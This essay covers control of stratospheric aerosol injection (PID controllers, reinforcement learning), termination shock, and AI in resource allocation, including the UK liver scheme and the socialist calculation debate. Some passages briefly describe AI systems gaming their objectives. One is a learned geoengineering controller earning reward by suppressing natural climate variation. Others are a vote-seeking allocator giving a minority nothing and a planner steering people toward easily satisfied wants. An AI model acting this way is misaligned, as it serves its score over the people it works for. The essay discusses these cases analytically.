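### Cooling the planet with particles

The most studied way to manage the temperature is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or fine solid particles about 20 kilometres up, where winds would spread them around the world and they would reflect some sunlight back into space. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect for a year or two. According to *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026), reflecting about 1% of incoming sunlight would offset the heat trapped by all the greenhouse gases people have added since 1850. Waxman and colleagues work for Stardust Labs, an Israeli company developing such a system.

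The method is attractive because it would be quick and cheap. It could start to lower global temperatures within months, as Lazard (2026) points out in *Planetary Power*, a Carnegie Endowment collection. Several governments could each afford even a very large programme alone. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) uses the highest cost estimates then available for a programme of that size, about $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run it.

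However, the particles would only mask warming. Carbon dioxide would stay in the air and continue to acidify the oceans. The particles would also fall out of the stratosphere after a year or so, so someone would have to keep replacing them. The amount would need regular adjustment as emissions continued and volcanoes erupted.

### How the controllers work

Climate scientists already use automatic controllers to make these adjustments in simulations. The controllers use ordinary engineering methods rather than AI, and their main formulas fit on a page. *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering* (Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, 2017) described the version that most large studies have used since.

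This controller has targets for three measures of surface temperature. *T*₀ is the global average. *T*₁ weights the temperature at each latitude ψ by sin ψ before averaging. This weight runs from −1 at the South Pole to +1 at the North Pole, so *T*₁ rises when the north warms more than the south, which can shift the tropical rains. *T*₂ uses the weight ½(3 sin²ψ − 1), which is −½ at the equator and 1 at both poles, so it rises when the poles warm more than the tropics. To hit the targets, the controller can vary how much sulphur dioxide aircraft release at 15° and 30° north and south.

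The controller starts from a forecast, which engineers call the feedforward. In the climate model, the global temperature would rise by 0.0595°C a year without intervention. One extra unit of aerosol optical depth, a measure of how much light the particles block, lowers it by 5.26°C. The optical depth therefore has to increase by about 0.011 units (0.0595/5.26) each year to offset the warming.

Forecasts go wrong, so the controller also uses feedback. After each simulated year it calculates the error, meaning the actual temperature minus the target, and corrects the next year's optical depth. For the global average, the correction is

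Δℓ₀ = 0.028 × (this year's error) + 0.028 × (sum of all yearly errors so far)

The first part of the formula is the proportional term, which reacts to the present error. The second is the integral term, which builds up as long as an error persists.

Suppose the planet is 0.2°C too warm for two years and exactly on target in the third. After the first year, the proportional and integral terms are 0.0056 each, so the correction is 0.0112 units, which takes about 0.9 million extra tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year in this model. After the second year, the integral term doubles to 0.0112 and the correction rises to 0.0168. After the third, the proportional term drops to zero but the integral term stays at 0.0112, which keeps the extra particles in place. Without them the planet would warm again. If the planet became too cold, the negative errors would shrink the integral term.

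The two factors of 0.028 are called gains. Larger gains would correct errors sooner but might make the temperature swing back and forth around the target. Kravitz and colleagues chose gains that give a response time of about five years.

The controller makes the same correction whether the planet is too warm because of a bad forecast, a change in emissions or a natural fluctuation. It needs only one decision a year, so a committee of ministers could approve every change, whereas an electricity grid must be adjusted too quickly for people to approve each adjustment.

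### What the simulations achieved

Kravitz and colleagues ran the controller from 2020 to 2099 with very high greenhouse gas emissions and set it to hold all three temperatures at their 2020 levels. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.19°C for the global average, 0.06°C for the difference between hemispheres and 0.04°C for the difference between equator and poles.

*CESM1(WACCM) Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering Large Ensemble Project* (Tilmes, Richter and colleagues, 2018) describes GLENS, a project that repeated the exercise 20 times with slightly different starting conditions. The controller again held the global average temperature steady, but it did less well with the temperature contrast between equator and poles, which by 2100 had shifted by about 15% of the change expected without intervention. By then the controller was injecting 52 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year,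 roughly five times what Mount Pinatubo put into the stratosphere in 1991. At about 10 million tonnes for each degree of cooling, that would mask about 5°C of warming.

Few people now expect emissions that high. *Assessing Responses and Impacts of Solar climate intervention on the Earth system* (Richter, Visioni and colleagues, 2022) introduced ARISE-SAI, which assumes moderate emissions and starts the intervention in 2035, with a target of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels. On average over ten runs, the controller kept close to all three targets, and most of the world stayed within 0.5°C of its 2020–2039 reference temperature.

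Global rainfall decreased slightly. Northern South America, South Africa and the northern tip of Australia became drier than in the reference period, while India became wetter. The North Atlantic stayed too cool and parts of North America too warm. Richter and colleagues expected differences like these, because blocking sunlight can't exactly reverse the effects of greenhouse gases.

The controller's injection latitudes also differed unexpectedly between simulations. In GLENS, about 80% of the sulphur dioxide went in at 30°N and 30°S. In ARISE-SAI, which had the same kinds of target but a newer climate model and lower emissions, most of it went in at 15°S. The controller met the targets in both models, which is partly reassuring. But the difference means that nobody could have told a government in 2018 where the particles would mostly go, and the side effects depend partly on that.

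All of these results come from climate models. Nobody can check them with a controlled trial, because that would require a second, untreated Earth for comparison. Waxman and colleagues concede that laboratory work and small outdoor experiments can't show what a global programme would do to the climate.

### Letting an AI system learn the strategy

Three temperatures leave out most of what people care about, including rain. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (de Witt and Hornigold, 2019) proposes managing the injections with reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries many actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher score, called the reward. The system would control injections in 73 bands of latitude and train on a fast approximation of a climate model. The reward could give more weight to some regions, such as those with more people.

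Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025), in *Solar Geoengineering Strategies Based on Reinforcement Learning*, tried a smaller version in a simplified climate model. They doubled the carbon dioxide at once and let a neural network set the amount of aerosol in seven latitude bands every month. Its reward fell whenever temperature, or rainfall minus evaporation, moved away from present-day values. The network began with random choices and improved its score from −400 to a best of −99 after 34 practice runs of 30 years each (a perfect score would be zero). The researchers have not yet compared it with the standard controllers, so it is too early to say that it works better.

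Those practice runs add up to more than a thousand simulated years, and the network spent most of them making mistakes. A real system would have to learn in models first and could carry the models' errors into the atmosphere. Quan and colleagues also worried that the network might earn extra reward by suppressing natural variation in the climate, which was not part of its task. They avoided this by scoring five-year averages.

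They acknowledge that a learned strategy may be hard to understand intuitively. An engineer can check Kravitz and colleagues' correction with a pocket calculator, whereas a neural network might change the aerosol over Africa for reasons nobody can reconstruct. A person could still come to know what the network would do and answer for it, as tracing requires, but only after far more testing.

Choosing the reward would also settle some political questions. Quan and colleagues weighted places by area, so a square kilometre of empty ocean counted as much as one in the middle of Lagos. In another experiment they counted only temperatures in the tropics. These are reasonable choices for a first study. In a real programme, whoever wrote the reward would decide whose climate mattered, and a system that adjusted the weights itself would take over the choice of aims.

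### Who sets the thermostat

Engineers in this field are unusually frank about which decisions they shouldn't make. Kravitz and colleagues call choosing the objectives "a task that we are not qualified to undertake". *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) treats finding the best target temperature as an outer problem, separate from the controller. Waxman and colleagues leave the choice to a wider community, which would have to decide which harms matter most.

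Suppose a group of low-lying islands wants the planet held at 0.5°C above pre-industrial levels, because the sea is already flooding its wells. A northern country whose ports freeze every winter would prefer 2°C. If both losses grow with the square of the distance from the preferred temperature, the target with the smallest total loss is a weighted average of the two wishes. Equal weight for each government gives 1.25°C. If the islands have 1 million people and the northern country 140 million, equal weight for each person gives 1.99°C. A good controller could hold either temperature to within about 0.2°C, but its accuracy is no argument for one over the other. (Combining conflicting preferences is a problem for anyone who allocates anything, so it isn't peculiar to the climate.)

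The form of a target can matter as much as its numerical value. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, warmed the oceans of a simulated planet by 4°C and had an optimiser work out how much to cool five bands of ocean. They tried one target based on the average temperature over land and another that also accounted for how temperatures varied from place to place. The only difference in the optimiser's formula was one coefficient, which was 0 for the first target and 0.5 for the second.

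Both versions removed a similar share of the warming over land, about 92% for the version that tracked the pattern. But the version that tracked only the average concentrated its cooling on the equator and left the region too dry, by about as much as the warming had made it too wet. Tracking the pattern made the error in equatorial rainfall almost ten times smaller and required about 10% more cooling effort. A farmer in Gabon would have a large stake in this choice of target but would probably never hear of it.

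This result also supports using more capable AI. A better target helped the equator with little harm to anyone else, and a superintelligent system might find many improvements like it. It might also settle some of the factual disagreements in the dispute over the thermostat, by showing some governments that they are wrong about what would happen to their harvests.

The remaining disputes could grow, because a system that can adjust 73 bands gives governments 73 numbers to argue about instead of one global setting. Some goals also conflict physically, and *Expanding the design space of stratospheric aerosol geoengineering to include precipitation-based objectives* (Lee, MacMartin and colleagues, 2020) explored trade-offs among them. Precise control would also change how people see bad weather. A drought would look like the operator's choice, even in years when it was only bad luck.

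Because the method is cheap, the country that wants the most cooling might act alone and impose its preferred climate on everyone else. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the free-driver problem. However, the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the global temperature. A country that objected could try to cancel the cooling, perhaps by releasing a gas that warms the planet. Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping solar geoengineering through technical means*, thought that this ability might deter a country from acting alone but could also make international politics less stable.

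### Research, companies and rules in 2025 and 2026

No global body has the authority to choose a target. According to Lazard, the UN Environment Assembly adopted neither of the two resolutions on reflecting sunlight that member states proposed. Government policies differ. In 2025 the British government's research agency ARIA committed about £57 million to research on cooling the planet, including small outdoor experiments, while Florida banned releases meant to alter the weather or climate.

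Private investment has outpaced regulation. Stardust raised $60 million in 2025 and is developing solid particles that it hopes will be safer than sulphur. Three of its staff helped write *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), a laboratory study of candidate materials.

Waxman and colleagues published specific safety requirements. Operators should be able to change the cooling within a month and vary it by 20-degree bands of latitude. Ozone loss should stay below ozone's natural year-to-year variation. Waxman and colleagues also suggest tagging particles so that anyone who collects one can tell when and where it was released. These proposals are sensible, and they accept that governments are responsible for the final rules. But a company that hopes to sell the system has written the most detailed draft, and governments without their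 own experts may end up starting from it.

Open research could give governments more independence. *Data to evaluate the regional impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection* (Zarakas, Chay and colleagues, 2026), released by the non-profit CarbonPlan, provides more detailed local data, derived from global simulations, that anyone can use. A ministry in Ghana could use this data to study how a programme might affect the country without relying on the operator's forecast.

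Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* proposes three phases for the remaining research on sulphur, from desk studies to the release of enough material to see how particles spread around the world. If they ran one after another, they would take 10 to 22 years and cost roughly $370 million to $1.4 billion. Reflective estimates that the third would reduce uncertainty about the cooling effect by about 66%. A fourth phase, "monitored cooling", would compare predictions with what happens as the planet begins to cool, by which point research is hard to distinguish from deployment.

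### Termination shock

If aircraft stopped flying while the particles were masking a lot of warming, that warming would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock. According to Parker and Irvine, this would happen only if the particles were masking a lot of warming and the flights stopped suddenly and did not resume for many months.

Suppose a programme has masked 1.2°C of warming when it stops for good. Human activity warmed the planet by about 0.27°C per decade in the ten years to 2024. If all of the masked warming came back over 20 years, the planet would warm by 0.6°C per decade, a little over twice that rate. If it came back over 10 years, the planet would warm by 1.2°C per decade, more than four times that rate. Continuing greenhouse gas emissions would add further warming.

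The models Parker and Irvine cite suggest that the slower figure is closer for the first decade, but much of the warming would come early. About a quarter of the eventual response to a sudden change arrives within one year, and about half within ten. For a programme masking 1.2°C, a quarter is 0.3°C, about as much as the world now warms in 11 years. Because the particles would take a year or so to fall out, this 0.3°C would probably be spread over the first two or three years, which would still give farmers, forests and coral reefs very little time to adjust.

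A small programme carries much less risk. Parker and Irvine adopt 0.2°C of extra warming per decade as a tentative limit. About half of the masked warming returns in the first decade after a programme stops, so operators could mask roughly 0.4°C and stop suddenly without exceeding that limit.

### An off switch that nobody can use

Anyone in charge of aerosol injection could stop it in the first few years simply by keeping the aircraft on the ground. After 40 years, that would still stop the injection, but it could do more harm than the problem people were trying to end.

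Suppose a programme has masked 1.2°C of warming by 2075, and a region of 80 million people has had eight dry years in ten. Its government blames the particles and asks for the flights to end. Even if it is right, stopping would cause a termination shock in every other region and perhaps in its own. The operator can therefore refuse in good faith. As the programme masks more warming, people will put up with more harm before they stop it.

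People therefore need to discover serious faults early, which would be difficult. Waxman and colleagues note that natural swings in regional weather can hide the effect of the particles for years or decades. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026) tested whether a statistical program could use yearly temperature, rainfall and sea ice to tell which of five injection strategies a simulated operator was following. The program could do so only 8 to 14 years after deployment began. Global average temperature was the least useful clue because all five strategies aimed for the same value.

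Stopping becomes dangerous once the operator is masking 0.4°C of warming. If the operator only held the temperature steady while greenhouse gases kept adding 0.27°C per decade, that would take about 15 years. It would happen well before then if the operator also cooled the planet by half a degree in the first ten years. Governments might have a year or more to stop safely after getting good evidence in the first case, but they might have no time in the second.

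Governments could get other evidence sooner by tracking the aircraft and measuring the particles directly, instead of working backwards from the weather. That would show what the operator was doing, but not how this affected rainfall in any one place.

A country with no say over the climate target could still get an excellent climate, but it would be dominated by an operator who could alter its rainfall at will. The programme might raise the country's welfare while reducing its control over its own future.

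### Backup aircraft and a slow phase-out

Parker and Irvine think people have exaggerated the danger of termination shock, mainly by studying how bad it would be and neglecting how likely it is. They argue that people would have several months to repair the system or send up other aircraft before temperatures rose much. If the particles have a lifetime of about a year, 92% of them would still be in place a month after the last flight, and it would take more than eight months for half of them to disappear.

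Backup equipment in several countries would protect against most attacks and disasters. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, even after a catastrophe. Parker and Irvine calculate that if the economy of China or the United States shrank by 70%, that country could still run the programme for less than 1% of its remaining output. For comparison, the Second World War cut Europe's output by 21%. But a nuclear war or an extreme pandemic could still stop every operator at once, and the rapid warming that followed would make recovery harder.

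Parker and Irvine also expect opponents to behave sensibly. People who campaign against a nuclear power plant want it closed safely, and a government that hated the programme would probably likewise ask for a gradual end. This seems plausible, but they themselves mention New Orleans and Fukushima, where people failed to take precautions against a foreseeable disaster.

If an AI ran the system, spare aircraft would be a useful backup only if people also knew how much to inject and where. If the AI used the 2017 controller, any country with a competent climate institute could take over. If it used a neural network that ran on one company's computers, other countries might have the aircraft but lack this knowledge. Parker and Irvine note that a cyberattack could conceivably disable an entire system at once, and relying on one piece of software would add to that risk. An easy precaution would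 be to keep the simple controller ready and have people practise running it.

Backups that prevent a sudden stop also make the programme harder to end, because no country can end it alone if several can keep the cooling going. Parker and Irvine call this a double-edged sword, since poor regions that suffered serious harm might be unable to force a halt. The backups they propose protect people against accidents but do little for those on the losing side of the decision.

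A slow phase-out would avoid the shock. At 0.2°C per decade, ending a programme that masks 1.2°C of warming would take 60 years. A government that decided to stop would have to rely on its successors to continue the phase-out for about fifteen four-year terms. Waxman and colleagues ask for a system that can phase down over "years to a decade". Such a system could presumably phase down more slowly, but removing 1.2°C of cooling in ten years would be far too fast by Parker and Irvine's standard, under which ten years is enough for only about 0.2°C.

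A 60-year phase-out would still let the masked warming return, though at a bearable pace. To stop without that warming, people would have to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide causes roughly 0.45°C of warming, so undoing 1.2°C would mean removing about 2.7 trillion tonnes. According to Waxman and colleagues, novel methods such as direct air capture now remove around 100,000 tonnes a year. At that rate, the removal would take 27 million years. AI may find much cheaper methods, and people could adopt those plant by plant, as they would a better battery. Every tonne that a steelworks or a bus company avoids emitting also reduces the warming that the particles have to mask, so people can safely ground the aircraft sooner.

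## Resource allocation: deciding who gets what

Governments that want different temperatures are disagreeing about one number. An organisation that allocates livers, flats or public contracts has to settle the same kind of disagreement with every decision, and it can usually name the people who lose. A trial can show whether a drug works even if people disagree about whose illness matters most, but it can't show which of twenty patients should get the only liver.

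Allocating resources means weighing people against each other. Anyone who delegates allocation to an AI system therefore lets it choose aims as well, unless people have already set the weights. People sometimes believe they have set the weights when they haven't.

### Three health plans for one city

Imagine a city with three districts of equal size that can afford one of three health plans. The table gives the extra healthy years that each plan would bring to an average resident in each district.

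| Plan | North | Centre | South | Sum | Smallest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 100 |
| Equal | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 216 |
| Mixed | 8 | 8 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 256 |

The lopsided plan has the largest total benefit. The equal plan gives the most to the district that benefits least. The mixed plan has the largest product of the districts' benefits, a measure that rewards high benefits but heavily penalises leaving one district with almost nothing. All of these rules have serious defenders, and an official could follow any of them without making a medical or arithmetical error.

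Economists can write the three rules as settings of a single number, ε, which measures how much an allocator dislikes inequality. If *u* is the benefit to a district, a plan's score is the total over all districts of

*u*^(1−ε) / (1−ε)

When ε is 0, the score is the sum. As ε approaches 1, the score ranks plans in the same order as the product, and as ε becomes very large, the ranking comes to depend only on the worst-off district. In this city, the lopsided plan wins if ε is below about 0.2, the mixed plan wins from there up to 2, and the equal plan wins above 2.

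An AI system could calculate this score for a million plans, but it could not learn from medical data what ε should be or how much a child's years should count against a pensioner's. It could ask the residents and average their answers, but somebody would have to decide whether to use the average and whether to count children's answers.

The residents could vote on the plans instead. North and Centre both do best under the lopsided plan, so it would beat either alternative by two districts to one. Here the winning plan also has the highest sum, but that won't always happen. The same two districts would prefer a plan worth 7, 7 and 0 to the equal plan, even though its sum of 14 is lower.

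Superintelligence might help most here by finding a better plan. One worth 9, 9 and 7 would beat the other three on every measure in the table, and the officials could stop arguing about ε. North and Centre might still object, since each would get a year less than under the lopsided plan. Much political argument may likewise persist because good options are scarce. But once the system has found every improvement that helps all the districts, the remaining plans trade one district's gain against another's loss, and someone still has to choose among them.

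### How Britain allocates livers

Britain's health service has used a formula to make such choices since 2018. Under the National Liver Offering Scheme, most patients on the national waiting list get a score for each liver that becomes available, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer. The formula uses ordinary statistical models, which are much simpler than the systems Amodei has in mind, but its history is unusually well documented.

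The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, says the health service considered three goals for allocating livers. The first was to treat the sickest patients first, which would keep deaths on the waiting list low. The second was to give livers to the patients likely to live longest afterwards, which would get the most use from each liver. The third was to give them to the patients whose lives a transplant would extend the most, compared with how long they would live without one. According to the charity, these goals can't all be given equal weight because each would lead to a different person receiving the liver.

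In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues used registry data to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They simulated how the health service would have allocated livers under each model alone and under a score that combined them. The UK's allocation scheme uses the combined score, which is meant to measure benefit.

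The allocation system applies to livers from donors who died of a brain injury, which are about half of all donated livers. When a donor is declared dead after their heart stops, doctors at the nearest transplant centre decide who gets the liver. Children and people whose livers have suddenly failed are on separate lists.

### A five-year limit

The score uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient. Roughly, it is

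expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

where both terms count only the next five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, trace the scheme's treatment of the young to this limit.

Without a transplant, a hypothetical woman of 30 would live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years, and a hypothetical man of 62 would live for 2. With the liver, each could expect about 4.5. The score is the difference, so she scores 1, he scores 2.5, and he gets the offer. Over their whole lives, however, the liver might give her another 30 years and him another 10. The formula predicts roughly 4.5 years after a transplant for most groups, because about 85% of patients survive for five years. The post-transplant part of the score therefore hardly varies, and Narayanan and colleagues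 conclude that a formula meant to measure benefit mostly measures need.

The designers chose five years because they had data for that period readily available and lacked longer records. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned that the limit would understate what younger patients gain, and that these patients had not yet had the chance to live their lives. The designers kept the limit. Probably no one at the health service decided that a 30-year-old's later decades should count for nothing, but a limit chosen for lack of data had much the same effect.

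The scheme also did some good. After it began, livers moved from younger to older patients, death rates evened out across ages, and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the formula saves more lives than the system it replaced. A health service that had openly chosen to help the sickest first could reasonably defend that record, but this one had said it was allocating livers by how much patients would benefit.

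A different fault affected patients with liver cancer. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe, Harrison and colleagues reported that these patients rarely received a liver through the score in its first three years. They were 1.58 times as likely as other patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.06). When the researchers added tumours to simulated patients without cancer and recalculated their scores, the patients' chances of an offer fell, because the formula predicted that cancer would help them survive without a transplant.

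Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the designers built separate models for patients with and without cancer, using data on different groups of people. Better statistics can correct an error like that, and a more capable AI system would probably have caught it before the scheme opened. But better statistics can only partly solve the age problem. Longer records would show how many years a young patient gains, but not whether 30 years for her should outweigh an older patient's greater risk of dying next month.

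### How patients found out

Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, found out by accident that a score would determine whether she got a liver. Narayanan and colleagues recount her case from a *Financial Times* investigation published in November 2023. Her liver doctors knew very little about the score and could not override it, and she had no way to appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, she was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand.

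She then found a web app that calculates the score. Its makers included Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and co-author of the letter about cancer. The app let her see how the formula treated someone like her without reading its equations. A liver specialist told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. In 2024, research in *The Lancet* confirmed a severe bias against younger patients.

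The health service re-estimated the score in October 2022 to correct the bias against cancer patients. In May 2023 it set one factor, whether a patient was already in hospital, to zero in the models for patients without cancer, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. A full review followed, which asked patients and their families for their views. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the reviewers had finished and that Ian Rowe, another co-author of the letter about cancer, would help lead the implementation.

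So people were able to change the outcome, but it took an unusually persistent patient, a surgeon who could build software, a newspaper and about ten years from the first warning. The people who ran the scheme had control throughout, while a patient who died on the list in 2020 had none and may not have known the formula existed.

Narayanan and colleagues do not want to go back to doctors choosing privately with little accountability. A formula's designers have to write down their criteria, so other people can dispute them. The researchers worry more that automation favours whatever is easy to calculate. For instance, no committee would want to decide how many points a patient loses for drinking, so a formula that maximises years of life can be adopted without anyone having argued for it. Among other remedies, they suggest collecting longer records and requiring the formula to produce an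 age distribution that society accepts. Both are sensible, but for the second, people would first have to agree on which distributions are acceptable.

A superintelligent system might end the argument over who gets a liver transplant by finding a way to grow livers in a laboratory, which would be much better than any scoring rule. But goods that nobody can manufacture, such as a seat in parliament or a house on a particular beach, would remain scarce, and a health service with plenty of livers would still have to divide a limited budget.

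### Democratic AI

Allocators can also let the people affected judge a rule by its results. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to do this in an online game that people played for real money.

Players started with different numbers of coins and chose how many to keep and how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grew, and a redistribution rule divided it among them. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people contributed and voted. A reinforcement learning system tested rules on these artificial players and gradually favoured the rules that won more votes. New groups of people then played under the AI's rule and under a rival rule, and voted for the one they preferred.

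The AI's rule won a majority against rules designed by human players and was more popular than several standard ones. It partly made up for the unequal start and penalised free riders, who kept their coins and relied on everyone else's.

An example shows why those features are hard to combine. Ana starts with 10 coins and three other players start with 2 each. Ana puts in 5, the others put in everything, and the fund grows by 60%, from 11 coins to 17.6. If the fund pays players in proportion to the coins they put in, Ana ends with 13 and the others with 3.2 each. If it pays them in proportion to the *share* of their own coins they put in, Ana ends with about 7.5 and the others with about 5 each. The other three will outvote Ana and choose payment by share.

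But Ana ended with fewer coins than she started with. In the next game she may keep all 10, and then the others will get 3.2 each, the same as they would have had under the rule they rejected. A popular rule has to help the poorer players without giving the richest a reason to stop contributing. Designing such a rule is hard, and it is encouraging that an AI system did better at it than people.

Koster and colleagues delegated the search for a rule to the AI system, but they had an unusually good check on the result, because people tried the rule and their votes determined whether it had succeeded. The researchers had also set the aim themselves by deciding that the best rule was the one most players preferred.

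The usual objections to majority voting apply to that aim. Ana lost her vote three to one, but we can't tell from the result whether her complaint was fair. A system that seeks votes has no incentive to limit how much the losers lose, and in the city with three districts it could learn to offer two of them 7 and the third nothing. Everyone affected by the game could vote after trying both rules, but a pension reform affects people who are not yet born, and nobody can live through two versions of it before choosing. People may also judge a rule differently when their rent depends on it.

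Some of the same researchers later trained an AI system to allocate a shared resource that players could either sustain or run down. This time the goal was to maximise the players' total return instead of their votes. The system did better than standard rules. The researchers then studied its behaviour and wrote a similar rule that they could explain, and players preferred the explainable version. This approach is promising for tracing because people end up running a rule they understand.

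### The socialist calculation debate

Planning an entire economy is far harder than allocating a single kind of good, such as livers or coins. Economists have argued for a century about whether anyone could do it without markets, and Amodei is somewhat sceptical that even very capable AI could.

Ludwig von Mises started the argument over central planning in 1920. A planner choosing between a steel bridge and a stone one needs to compare their costs, which requires prices for steel, stone and labour. If the state owns every steelworks and quarry, nobody trades steel or stone, so no meaningful prices form. Even a planner who knows how many tonnes each bridge needs can't tell which one wastes less.

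The Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that planners could set prices themselves and correct them by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for steel and tell managers to keep producing until making one more tonne would cost as much as that price. The board would then raise the price if factories ran short of steel and lower it if steel piled up.

For example, factories might want 100 − 2*p* tonnes of steel when the price is *p*, while steelworks produce 3*p*. At a price of 10, factories want 80 tonnes and get 30, a shortage of 50. If the board repeatedly raises the price by a tenth of the shortage, it goes to 15, then 17.5, then 18.75, and approaches 20, where both quantities are 60 tonnes. The board doesn't need to know either formula. This is feedback, as in the climate controllers, and an AI system could run it as a delegated operation. In an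 essay published in 1967, after his death, Lange suggested that computers had made the market itself look like an outdated calculating device.

One objection to planning was that the calculation was too big. Planners want the most valuable output from limited supplies, and the computing time that standard methods need to solve such problems grows roughly with the number of variables to the power of 3.5. If one problem takes a second, a problem with a thousand times as many variables takes about a thousand years.

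However, most products need only a few others as direct inputs. A bakery uses flour and electricity but no ship propellers. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell, who advocate computerised planning, have long argued that methods that exploit this make the calculation manageable. Computers and algorithms will keep improving, and AI can help with both, so it would be unwise to oppose planning today on the grounds that the calculation is too hard.

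### Hidden knowledge, changing wants and false reports

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek asked where the numbers in the calculation would come from. Much of the knowledge needed to allocate resources is scattered among people who hold small, temporary pieces of it, such as a shipper who knows which freighter is leaving half empty. Prices let others act on this knowledge without having it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know why.

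AI weakens this objection too. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) doubt most grand claims about AI, but they think language models could greatly ease Hayek's problem inside large organisations. A model might connect paperwork in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida that no official would have read alongside it.

Tacit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words, is harder to collect. A baker may know from the feel of the dough that today's flour is damp, but she couldn't write down what she feels. A sufficiently capable robot could learn to judge the dough by touch. Tacit knowledge is therefore a serious obstacle for a planner who has to collect facts from people, but a smaller one for an AI system that does the work itself. Solving Hayek's problem this way could reduce human agency, because the economy would no longer need the baker's knowledge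 and she would lose the part of her job that made a difference.

People also don't always know what they want until they see it. Someone who would never have asked for a cargo bike borrows a neighbour's, then sells her own car. An AI system could predict many such changes from past behaviour, but these predictions are least reliable for new products. It could also offer people new things and watch what they choose, which is roughly what companies do now.

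If one central system chooses which products people ever see and measures success by how satisfied they are, it can score well by steering them towards wants that are easy to satisfy. Several competing sources of new products would give people a better chance of noticing what they had missed.

The hardest problem is that people have reasons to lie to planners. Suppose a factory can make 100 tractors a year. Its manager reports a capacity of 80, because an honest report would bring a target of 100, which he would miss if a machine broke. Even with more computing power, the planner would still be relying on a false number. In Maoist China, as Farrell and Shalizi recall, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

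Economists have designed rules under which people gain nothing by lying. If the highest bidder at a sealed auction pays only the second-highest bid, for example, nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. But such rules have limits that greater intelligence can't remove. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved one for a buyer and a seller who each know privately what an item is worth to them, when it is uncertain which of them values it more. No rule can ensure that the item changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, while both take part willingly, neither gains by lying and nobody outside pays a subsidy.

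A planner can escape this result by paying a subsidy or forcing people to take part. The planner can also watch them so closely that they have no private information left, and AI makes that much cheaper. A planner who could see inside every factory and household would get better numbers, but the people there would be open to interference in almost anything they did. That would be domination even if the planner were kind. (People could also use their own AI systems to hide things, so it isn't certain that the planner would win.)

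Even if AI overcame all these problems, the planner would know only how to produce whatever combination of goods society chose. Markets weigh people's wants by how much they can spend, so a rich person's second home can count for more than a poor family's first. A planned economy would need different weights, and somebody would have to choose them.

### Can AI replace the officials?

Officials make many of these choices now. Farrell and Shalizi argue that AI could not completely replace them, not even artificial general intelligence, at least in any version developed from current methods. They are responding partly to Bullock, Hammond and Krier, who suggested in 2025 that one vast AI system might carry out all the tasks of a bureaucracy, but acknowledged that this could make the state harder to understand and its citizens less free.

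Farrell and Shalizi mainly argue that optimisation needs a single measure of success, whereas public bodies have several conflicting aims. The Work Projects Administration, an American agency of the 1930s, was supposed to help unemployed people immediately and revive the economy, and a project that served one aim could neglect the other. Officials at every level deal with such conflicts and often revise the aims as they go. On this view, much of politics happens inside the bureaucracy, long after ministers have announced their goals.

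They also point out that every system for managing a large society relies on simplified descriptions that leave out detail. Their best example is the grading of grain in nineteenth-century Chicago. Grades let merchants trade grain without inspecting it, but they also let the owners of grain elevators mix just enough good grain into poor grain to reach a higher grade. The farmers felt robbed and had trouble explaining how. Sarah Meredith had a formula that someone could put into a web app, but AI systems simplify in ways that even their developers often can't describe, so people who lose out may find it even harder to explain what happened to them.

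Statistical models, they add, do well on average but less well in rare cases. A human official who meets a case that the rules didn't foresee can reconsider what the rules are for, while an algorithm may apply the usual category with misplaced confidence. Officials whose careers depend on an AI system's assessment will also learn to write reports that it rates highly.

An advocate of AI administration could reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that human officials can't optimise across conflicting aims either. They settle for something acceptable, and a capable AI system could do the same after consulting more people and comparing more past cases than any department could. The point about rare cases also looks weaker now that models can reason at length about a problem and have proved conjectures that defeated mathematicians for decades. Nobody can check a decision on an unusual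 benefits claim line by line, as they could a proof. That is a reason to test AI systems on unusual claims, but it gives little support to a prediction that they will always fail.

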